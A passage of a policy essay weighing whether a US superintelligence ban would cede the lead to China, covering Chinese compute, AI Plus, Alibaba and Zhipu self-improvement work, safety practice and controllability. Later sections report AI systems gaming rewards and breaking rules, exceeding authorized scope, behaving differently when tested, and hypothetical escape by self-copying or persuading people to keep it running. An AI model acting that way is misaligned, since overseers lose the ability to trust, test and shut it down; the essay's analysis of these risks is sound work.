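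The evidence on compute is mixed. China's AI chips are currently spread among many owners. But *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the central government is taking more control over where companies build data centers under the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities from 2026 to 2030. The October guidelines also discourage duplicate investment. Both measures could be attempts to avoid waste, which is how Chinese planners usually justify such rules, but they would also make it easier to concentrate compute later.

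*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds nothing in China like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away many of their best models and publish their methods. Secrecy is the weakest of the four tests, because a well-hidden project would leave the same public record as no project. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China isn't obviously racing in public. Still, a secret project large enough to overtake American companies would need a great many advanced chips, and Chinese companies openly complain that they don't have enough.

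So China fails most of the checklist, but the United States does too. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for human-level AI in 2024, but private companies still lead the American effort. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. Yet American companies are closest to superintelligence even without a state race, and Chinese companies could get there the same way. Proving that Beijing isn't racing therefore doesn't by itself answer the ceding argument.

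### The evidence for diffusion

The main policy is AI Plus, an August 2025 plan whose name recalls Internet Plus, an earlier program to bring the internet into traditional industries. Officials want AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to a *Foreign Policy* article summarized by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. It is unclear what the percentages measure. They might count companies that use at least one AI tool or devices sold with AI inside, and how hard it is to reach 90 percent would depend heavily on which. Whatever the measure, officials would meet the targets by installing AI in more places. Small specialized models would often be enough, and much of the plan depends on factory and logistics data that such models can use.

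Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries. In America, by contrast, people treat every safety incident or solved mathematics problem as evidence about whether human-level AI is close. Thompson's heading for this part of the interview describes AI as one of China's many technology bets, alongside cars and energy, but Sheehan said that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". A government that cares this much about AI could still want it mainly for manufacturing, but it would have a strong motive to change course if it came to believe that superintelligence mattered more.

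*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's preference for diffusion to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and used science and technology to drive agriculture, industry and defense. The economy has since grown roughly a hundredfold, and most Chinese people have experienced technology as better housing, transport and medicine. Bequelin thinks talk of a race obscures this relationship with technology. But he also says science helped rescue China from foreign aggression, and that history could lead Beijing to race. Leaders who believe technological weakness once left their country at the mercy of foreigners would be reluctant to let another country get superintelligence first.

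Beijing also wants its AI used abroad. Osaji argues that Chinese leaders recognize that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model, so they favor systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. This would explain why Chinese companies release so many open-weight models. But companies with few chips have another reason to release them, because users can run the models on their own hardware instead of the developer's.

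Some analysts doubt that China is good at spreading existing AI. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article, state companies and hospitals that rushed to install DeepSeek's model in early 2025 mostly put it on stand-alone machines without connecting it to their other software. Small hospitals lacked the computer systems to supply it with patient data, and many rural ones still kept records on paper. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese companies do, and the American market for business software is about ten times larger.

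These findings contradict the common claim that China leads in putting AI to use. They show that Beijing is having difficulty with its declared plan, not that it is secretly aiming for something else. They also affect how much the United States would lose under a ban, because if it already leads in diffusion, a ban that left existing AI legal would leave that lead in place.

It also matters whether China focuses on diffusion by choice or necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. Officials might keep to diffusion even with plenty of chips if they value useful AI more than superhuman AI, but if they have settled for what they can do with few chips, the strategy could change as the shortage eases. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is pursuing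 frontier AI and deploying it widely at the same time, which is plainly true of its companies, at least.

### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, makes the best-known case against the idea of a race. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat.

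The "missile gap" is one such case. In the late 1950s the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The Air Force based this figure on what Soviet factories could produce, and the figure was badly wrong. Analysts who infer from China's capacity that it is racing to superintelligence could make the same mistake. But the Soviet missile program was real and later produced far more than 500 missiles.

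Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than people often make it. It concerns the story that China seeks superintelligence as a means to permanent world domination, and he can be right about who tells that story even if Chinese companies want superintelligence for commercial reasons. Wu of Alibaba, for example, talks about super scientists and cloud computing, not about subduing America. The weaker version of the ceding argument doesn't depend on that story. Even the strong version could hold without the story, because a government that had not sought dominance might still use it once a Chinese company had made it possible.

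Thompson reports that several experts long insisted that China's government and companies were not devoting major resources to building AI smarter than human experts, but that this certainty is weakening. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told him that Chinese companies take both human-level AI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Chorzempa called himself an outlier, but public statements support his view. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is human-level AI, and executives at other companies have told investors that they are working on self-improvement.

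Only the thesis's claim about the state remains, and it still looks right. Nobody has produced a Chinese government document that presents superintelligence as the route to dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also warn that if American officials keep saying the winner will rule the world, Chinese officials may come to believe them. Critics of the race story should take this warning seriously even where they think he overstates it. Rendall and colleagues share the fear.

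### What the companies are aiming at

Alibaba's CEO, Eddie Wu, has been more explicit about superintelligence than any other Chinese executive. He presented his superintelligence roadmap in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, four weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. He described a path from general intelligence to autonomous action and then to systems that improve themselves. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), whose writer watched the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

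Wu was also selling cloud services. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that he predicted in the same speech that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market. A customer who believes that superintelligence is coming has more reason to sign up with one of them. Alibaba (2025) describes the $53 billion usually cited with the roadmap as a previously disclosed three-year program for AI infrastructure, which the company now intended to exceed. The $53 billion was therefore not new money for superintelligence. The data centers it pays for can train large models, but they also serve cloud customers.

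Wu's aim looked more concrete a year later. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*, he announced plans in September 2026 for a model with five to ten trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training), two to four times as many as Alibaba's largest, as part of an effort to advance toward superintelligence. He also claimed "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement. Alibaba says in a press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), that its model Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 rounds of designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors over a month of automated runs. By the company's own figures, the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. At the same event, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke of moving AI "from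 technological breakthroughs toward value creation", a goal consistent with AI Plus.

DeepSeek is smaller and less public about its plans. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building human-level AI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Private remarks are better evidence of a founder's plans than a keynote speech, though a founder might exaggerate to investors.

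Zhipu has gone furthest in earmarking money for AI self-improvement. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project". In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion and said that around 60 percent would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In that system, each model would generate much of the training data for the next, build practice tasks for it, and improve the software it runs on.

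So far, Zhipu has shown results mainly for the software. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes how the model GLM-5.3-Flash spent two weeks improving the system that serves it to users and roughly tripled that system's throughput. The engineers' main problem was giving the model useful feedback. A 20 percent drop in throughput, for example, doesn't show which part of the system is at fault, and a full test takes hours, so they built quick, narrow checks that the model could run after each change. In one case the model traced a blockage through code in two programming languages and cut the share of time lost to moving data from over 30 percent to under 1 percent.

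Tang called this the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement and wrote that Zhipu was still far from the real thing. People continue to set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. His modesty is justified, because running a model three times faster doesn't make it smarter. But faster runs let researchers try more experiments, and the same method could later apply to training. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang regards self-improvement as a critical path to human-level AI, while warning that it creates new risks for human oversight.

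Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His remark suggests that the idea is now ordinary in Chinese companies, though it doesn't show how much Tencent is spending on it. "The Last AI Built by Humans", a paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, maps five stages, from AI that carries out improvements designed by people to AI that keeps refining the methods of improvement, but gives no timetable.

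jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. That distinction could explain why their executives seem relaxed about the danger. Wu is an obvious exception, and the distinction offers less comfort than it seems to, since a company that succeeded at recursive self-improvement might not be able to stop at human level.

In another essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian found that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. If so, China would be unlikely to produce a fast takeoff. But Alibaba's 33 rounds and Zhipu's two weeks of tuning took place entirely in software, which is closer to Silicon Valley's idea of self-improvement than to the slow path she describes.

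### What the companies can afford

Alibaba's program of 380 billion yuan comes to about $18 billion a year. In his 2025 speech Wu put global AI investment over the previous year at $400 billion, so Alibaba's spending would be about 4 percent of the total. Four companies spending as much as Alibaba would together account for less than a fifth. The comparison is rough, because Wu didn't say exactly what he was counting and Alibaba has since promised to spend more, but it is consistent with the sixteenfold American advantage in compute.

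Supply shortages limit Alibaba more than money does. Wu acknowledged in September 2026 that shortages across the supply chain were limiting how fast Alibaba could build, and that demand far exceeded what it could supply. He wants 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, but we can infer little from that target about what Alibaba could do in the next two years. Alibaba's most powerful chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in early 2027.

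Qian considers most of the other advantages people attribute to China overrated for frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips and memory. Some well-known researchers have returned from America, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for testing ideas.

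Chinese companies can still continue despite all this. But without American work to follow, it is unlikely that several of them could reach superintelligence quickly and separately with their present resources.

### What they do about safety

Mint reports that Tang has promised what he calls "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems make decisions. Spending that much would use up a large part of what Zhipu has raised. If 60 percent of the September money goes to new models and self-training, only about $2 billion is left for everything else. Until Zhipu shows spending on safety research, the pledge is evidence only that its founder knows what people expect responsible companies to say.

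Practice is harder to judge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models in July 2025, which gives Chinese developers a local template but doesn't bind companies that haven't adopted it. The five-stage paper says developers should confirm in verified test environments that each self-made update is safe before deploying it. Zhipu's human review of high-risk changes is a simple version of this. Zilan Qian told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society as American researchers.

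The American and British government tests of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't settle the matter either, because they compare the models' abilities, such as hacking, and not how carefully developers tested the models before release. A useful comparison would involve asking companies in both countries which dangerous abilities they tested for, whether outsiders could check the results, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

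Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. That is sensible for a company six months behind, since someone else has usually met each problem first. But after an American halt, Chinese companies would pass today's frontier with no one ahead of them to find problems first. American safety researchers could keep working during a halt, but they would be studying weaker systems than the Chinese ones.

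### Whether a halt would start the race

Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence now, it might start if the United States stopped. This is the best reply to those who cite AI Plus against the argument that a ban would cede the lead, because Beijing chose its present strategy while American companies were ahead. A Chinese crash program now would mean spending enormous sums to overtake a rival with far more chips. If the United States stopped, the same program would face no American competition, and reaching superintelligence first would look more attainable.

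Beijing could move quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Suppose, for illustration, that five Chinese companies each hold a fifth of the country's training compute. A few officials could decide to put all of it behind one team, giving that team five times as much. By Scott Alexander's rough equivalence, in which ten times the compute is worth one to two years of progress, a fivefold increase would be worth about 8 to 17 months, which is more than China's present lag. In practice the gain would be smaller, though still large, because companies use different chips and software and rival teams don't merge easily. It would also come only once.

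China might also respond to an American halt by easing off. So far, Beijing seems to have been reacting to American advances more than pursuing superintelligence on its own initiative. When Anthropic released Mythos, officials pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Zhipu said that it had. If American advances drive these efforts, a halt would remove that pressure. Chinese leaders would also have less reason to fear being left behind, and could use scarce chips for the factories and services they say they want. Neither response is certain, and the Mythos example alone isn't enough to show which is more likely. China's response would depend largely on whether its leaders had come to believe that superintelligence is decisive, as American politicians tell them almost daily.

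For a legislator, the difference matters mostly because it affects how fast Chinese AI would advance after an American ban. If Beijing merely let its companies continue, their progress might slow once they had no Americans to follow, but a crash program could let them maintain or exceed their present pace. The absence of a state race today does not guarantee a slowdown, because Beijing could start one later.

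The other serious objection is that spreading existing AI also gives China the means to race to superintelligence. Factories that adopt AI create demand for Chinese chips, revenue for developers and work for engineers. Zhipu serves its models from more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. To do this, its engineers had to solve problems with memory, communication between chips and missing software, and they could use that experience in a race.

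Chips that can serve customers aren't always good for training. Zhipu's lack the memory and the fast links between chips that a large training run needs. But the distinction is fading because developers are using more of their compute for post-training, the stage in which they refine a model after its initial training. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. Much of post-training consists of having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding the successes, and generating those attempts is similar to serving customers. A country with many chips for running AI could therefore use more of them for frontier work than it could have a few years ago.

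In the short run, diffusion still competes with frontier research for scarce chips, because a chip that is busy running existing models for customers can't also train a new one. Over ten years the objection is much stronger, but it also applies to both countries. If Congress banned only superintelligence, American companies could keep selling existing AI, buying chips and training engineers, and would keep much of their ability to restart work on it. The broad reading of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would damage that ability by taking the best American models out of use. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against the Act than against a narrow ban.

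### Signs that Beijing had changed course

An observer can watch for the same things that the checklist contains, but nearly all of them have innocent explanations.

| Change in China | Why it would suggest a race | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A national plan makes superintelligence a goal, with a date | Officials and state banks direct money toward named goals | Local governments often use fashionable terms to attract investment |
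| The government merges laboratories or makes companies pool their chips | One team could train a much larger model | Rationing during a shortage, or closing wasteful projects |
| Leading companies stop publishing models and papers on self-improvement | Secrecy protects a lead | Companies want to charge for their models, or regulators think them dangerous |
| Chips move from customers to training while AI Plus misses its targets | Beijing is giving up diffusion for the frontier | Weak demand, or hospitals and factories that can't use the AI |

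Merging or pooling chips would be the strongest evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, because it would hurt powerful companies and their customers and would be difficult to hide. A new slogan would be the weakest evidence, since Chinese officials already call AI strategic in documents that are mostly about industry and could add the word "superintelligence" without giving anything up.

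In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Papers like "The Last AI Built by Humans" are a reason to think that Chinese work on self-improvement is not yet a state secret. It would be worrying if such papers suddenly stopped appearing.

But a government that feared dangerous AI would also restrict the release of models, so observers would have to judge Beijing's motive by what it did next. If it were being cautious, it would want training runs to slow and might welcome foreign inspectors, since inspection could reassure both sides. A government that was racing would speed up training in secret and strongly oppose inspection. American agencies could look for growing electricity use at large data centers and for researchers who leave their companies without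 appearing elsewhere. Congress could require the agencies to report on these signs every few months during a ban. The reports would be most useful in the roughly seven months before Chinese companies caught up.

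## Whether the winner could control a superintelligence or use the lead

Building superintelligence first would help China only if people in China could control it, and nobody knows whether anyone could. The companies closest to building it don't reliably keep their current systems within the limits they set. This suggests that control won't be easy, but it doesn't show that careful developers with enough time would fail.

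The fourth premise of the ceding argument is that the rival can control and use what it builds. This is false if no one can control a superintelligence, doubtful if only a careful developer can, and most plausible if whoever builds one can.

### What the argument is worth in each case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe no one is close to being able to control a superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call AI development "a race to suicide". If they are right, a Chinese superintelligence would kill China's leaders along with everyone else, and neither China nor the United States would gain anything by building one first.

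If no country could control a superintelligence, Castro's point for ITIF that a ban in one country leaves the danger in place would still hold. But it would be a reason to extend the ban to other countries, because racing would only bring the catastrophe sooner and a halt by the United States alone would only delay it.

If only a careful developer can control a superintelligence, the outcome depends on both who leads and how much they hurry. Suppose that making the system safe takes a year of extra work just before the end. A developer with a seven-month lead would have to skip five months of that work, persuade its rival to wait, or let the rival pass. A developer with a 14-month lead could finish the work with two months to spare. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one if Chinese developers took less care, but an American lead would be of little use if American developers were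 rushing. The ceding argument therefore supports staying ahead but gives little reason to go as fast as possible.

The argument is strongest if whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. In that case, even a careless Chinese company would get an obedient system. Racing would also be much less dangerous, because there would be no risk of losing control, only the risks of war and misuse. The outcome would depend on how much power the system gave its owner and how the owner used it.

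People can warn that AI could escape human control and then assume, without noticing, that the same systems will stay obedient. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei does this when he writes about China. The charge is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities for China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of misaligned AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. But he also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, and that claim needs evidence.

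### The case that a race defeats itself

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, and that national leaders can understand this. They conclude that leaders who understood it would sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its rulers know that nobody would win.

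The near-certainty of death is the weaker premise. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong. But Roussel and colleagues report that experts' median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. A leader who believed the median forecast could therefore take that gamble without being ignorant of the subject. Researchers think other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are more likely. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of disasters on that scale at one in ten or more.

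*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that what supporters of a race to superintelligence already believe makes racing extremely dangerous. These supporters believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know what is at stake, and care above all about their own survival. The paper assumes both without arguing for them, then traces how an American project would unfold from start to finish. It takes no position on how likely a loss of control is.

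Suppose Washington is close to superintelligence and Beijing believes that the system would leave China defenseless. Beijing then has a reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the system is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
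- The United States might keep its project secret. That would be hard, because the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers.
- China might hold its fire because it expected to win. That requires a very close race, in which neither country has time to spare for safety.

If the project got through this stage without a war, its developers would still have to control the system they had built. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. The faster it improved, the less time its developers would have to work out how to control it. If they did keep control of it, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over China.

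Assuming a decisive advantage does little to weaken this argument, because anyone who rejects that assumption also rejects the strong version of the ceding argument. The assumption that governments are rational and well informed is weaker. Rendall and colleagues, who agree with much of *The Manhattan Trap*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. A government that dismissed it would probably not start a preventive war, but it probably wouldn't see why it should stop either.

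Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational country builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is close to building one and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and that being at China's mercy would be as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. But Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would prefer a mutual halt to this gamble if each could trust the other. This supports a reciprocal commitment to stop, but not stopping alone while the chance that China goes ahead remains at 20 percent.

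The example also depends on treating subordination and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered extinction worse. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In the example, someone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination would hold back, as long as she expected China to control what it built.

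Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say a supporter of racing must believe that human-level AI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to race. They grant all four claims at first and argue that racing would still be a mistake, because its supporters count on alignment research to make it safe and alignment would prevent only one of five possible catastrophes. An AI that does what its owners want would not try to seize power. But its owners could still misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, many small disruptions could add up to a collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI little by little until they had no control left.

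Racing would also make alignment harder. Much safety research consists of measuring how dangerous a system is. A measurement protects people only if the developer can stop when the result is bad, and a developer in a race is under pressure to carry on. Racing also leaves less time for study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

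Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's weakest premise is that American restraint would make China substantially less likely to race. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. But many supporters of the ceding argument believe China is certain to race. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what China would do, and the Chinese evidence does not settle the question.

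Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the United States could lose it, it could cause a war, and humanity could lose control. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper is not independent support for it. The first danger is awkward for supporters of a unilateral ban to cite, because stopping alone makes it more likely that a rival will overtake the United States. Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the premise that China is not yet racing and would start mainly because the United States provoked it. That looks right for the Chinese state, but Chinese companies could cut corners on safety without any race between governments.

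These writers all compare a race with restraint on both sides, and none shows that the United States should stop alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to get there before others, so a country could keep developing AI at a moderate pace without racing. Rendall and colleagues mostly recommend more safety research, including research that one country does alone and then shares with its rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

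### The case for a careful leader

Many people who accept the danger still oppose a halt, because they expect researchers to solve the control problem and think stronger AI will help. Researchers often can't tell whether a result about a weak system will hold for a stronger one, so they learn more from the strongest systems available. AI could also do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people supervise other AI. If opponents of a halt are right, it would slow progress on both safety and capability.

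Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may work this way, but reply that many of the other safeguards are social. Legislatures have to pass laws, governments have to negotiate treaties, and institutions have to adapt, and stronger AI won't speed this up much. This is a good reason to slow down even if alignment turns out to have a technical solution, but a weaker reason to stop unless governments would use the time to put those safeguards in place.

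The optimists and pessimists also disagree about the kind of mind that training is likely to produce. Amodei has written that the pessimistic case contains a hidden assumption that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A critic replies in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that this is a conclusion the pessimists have argued for carefully. Their argument, as Rendall and colleagues summarize it, is that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to seek them. Small errors in training could be fatal if the pessimists are right, but developers may be able to notice and correct them as they go if Amodei is right.

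Amodei is also the best-known defender of the view that a careful company should lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would withhold its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing to build it would also be reckless. He says Anthropic tried to find a middle way by getting companies to compete on safety. In the same essay, he says he no longer thinks this is enough and has concluded that competition is moving too fast for caution to keep up.

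In 2024 Aschenbrenner answered this by proposing that the United States build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use the lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

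A lead long enough for safety work might also be long enough to frighten the other side. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window" for action. Another critic of Amodei says in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* that he overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. Nobody has shown that a lead of seven months, or of any length, would give a careful leader time to finish its safety work without provoking its rival to attack.

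A unilateral ban would prevent any American developer from leading, even a careful one. American researchers could still publish what they learned about alignment from weaker systems, and Chinese developers would have strong reason to use it, because they don't want to lose control of their AI either. How much this would help depends on whether methods that work on today's AI also work on much stronger AI, and the safety researchers who want access to the most advanced systems doubt that they do.

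### What the evidence on control shows so far

The heads of the leading American companies say they could lose control of their systems. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI named loss of control as one of two major risks. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow development. Executives have some commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, but they are also trying to sell these agents to businesses, and few customers want to hear that the seller might lose control of them.

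AI systems' behavior is better evidence than executives' statements about them. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by METR, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute on incidents in the summer of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI, developers reward a system for results that stand in for what they want. A capable system often finds ways to earn the reward that the developers did not intend, which may include breaking rules it understands.

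Developers have sometimes held back models. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a company in a close commercial race can still choose not to release a model. But a model can do harm while the company is testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

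Alignment research has made progress too. Researchers can now audit a model for goals it should not have and get useful work from systems they don't fully trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most researchers expect the methods for using untrusted systems to work only up to some level of capability, and that many observers think safety research is advancing much more slowly than AI itself. Testing has also become harder. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6 Astra, write that the most advanced systems can often detect a test and sometimes change their behavior in response. A good test result may therefore show only how a system behaves when it detects a test.

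None of this is direct evidence about superintelligence. In the incidents so far, people found out what the agents had done and could still switch them off. A superintelligence would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving almost any goal. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that it might send its code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. In that case, the rivalry between countries would help the system escape.

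Success in controlling present systems is weak evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence. A weak system may behave well because it can't get away with misbehaving, and people may become complacent as a result. Rendall and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, which governments have come to treat as though it will work forever because it has worked so far.

The record makes it less likely that any developer who built a superintelligence could control it. If that were true, the richest and most experienced companies should have little trouble controlling much weaker systems, but they have had a good deal. It is much harder to tell whether careful developers would succeed with more time or whether nobody could. Engineers may fix the present faults, as they have in many young technologies, or the faults may get worse as systems become more capable. A 2023 review by Rose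 Hadshar found little basis for great confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Incidents since then have made confident optimism harder to defend, but they don't prove that the pessimists are right.

This should also make Americans less sure that China could use a superintelligence it had built. If the leading American companies can't reliably contain their agents, it would be odd to assume that a company still catching up, with fewer chips for safety research, could contain a superintelligence. That makes it less likely that Beijing would rule the world with one, but more likely that a Chinese accident would harm everyone.

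### How a lead would become a decisive advantage

Even if Beijing controlled a superintelligence, it would still have to turn it into power over other countries. In the usual account, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, AI does most of the work that people do now, and large numbers of AI systems speed up science and engineering. The country that owns these systems becomes so much richer and more advanced that no other country can resist its armed forces.

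Katzke and Futerman think two further conditions must hold. The new system would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can resist that enemy's demands.

Whether the winner could dominate its rivals also depends on the size of its lead. Supporters of racing often imagine that a one-step lead would be decisive, so that an AI at level 30, say, would defeat everyone with an AI at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that the owner of a level 30 system could dominate only rivals still at level 15. In that case, China would have to reach superintelligence first and then pull far ahead. An American halt could help China do this only if it continued after China had caught up.

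Nuclear deterrence is the largest obstacle to domination. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States would not risk losing even one major city to win a war with China. If Chinese leaders think the same way, a Chinese superintelligence would have to find or disable almost every American submarine and missile, or build defenses that let almost nothing through. Some analysts worry that AI could do this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, by contrast, say a superintelligence would have the powers traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues write that, on that view, people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

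Fearon's argument is more convincing for AI that is only somewhat better than people. Nobody has a sound basis for predicting what a vastly more intelligent system could do to a submarine fleet. But someone who imagines a system with almost unlimited powers should also be much less confident that Chinese officials could control it.

Deterrence would also not protect the United States from harms short of conquest. A Chinese superintelligence might take over markets, win allies or paralyze American computer networks without giving any president a reason to launch a missile. Even a groundless fear that the superintelligence could destroy the American deterrent might make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

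New weapons take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that inventions lead to military dominance slowly and that armies depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. Bauschard makes the same objection to Amodei's example of Chinese domination through AI-driven drones, because someone would have to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the war. This would give the United States time to respond, though less if China already had much of the industry it needed. Cyberattacks would be faster because they need no new factories. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if its systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect the attack or recover.

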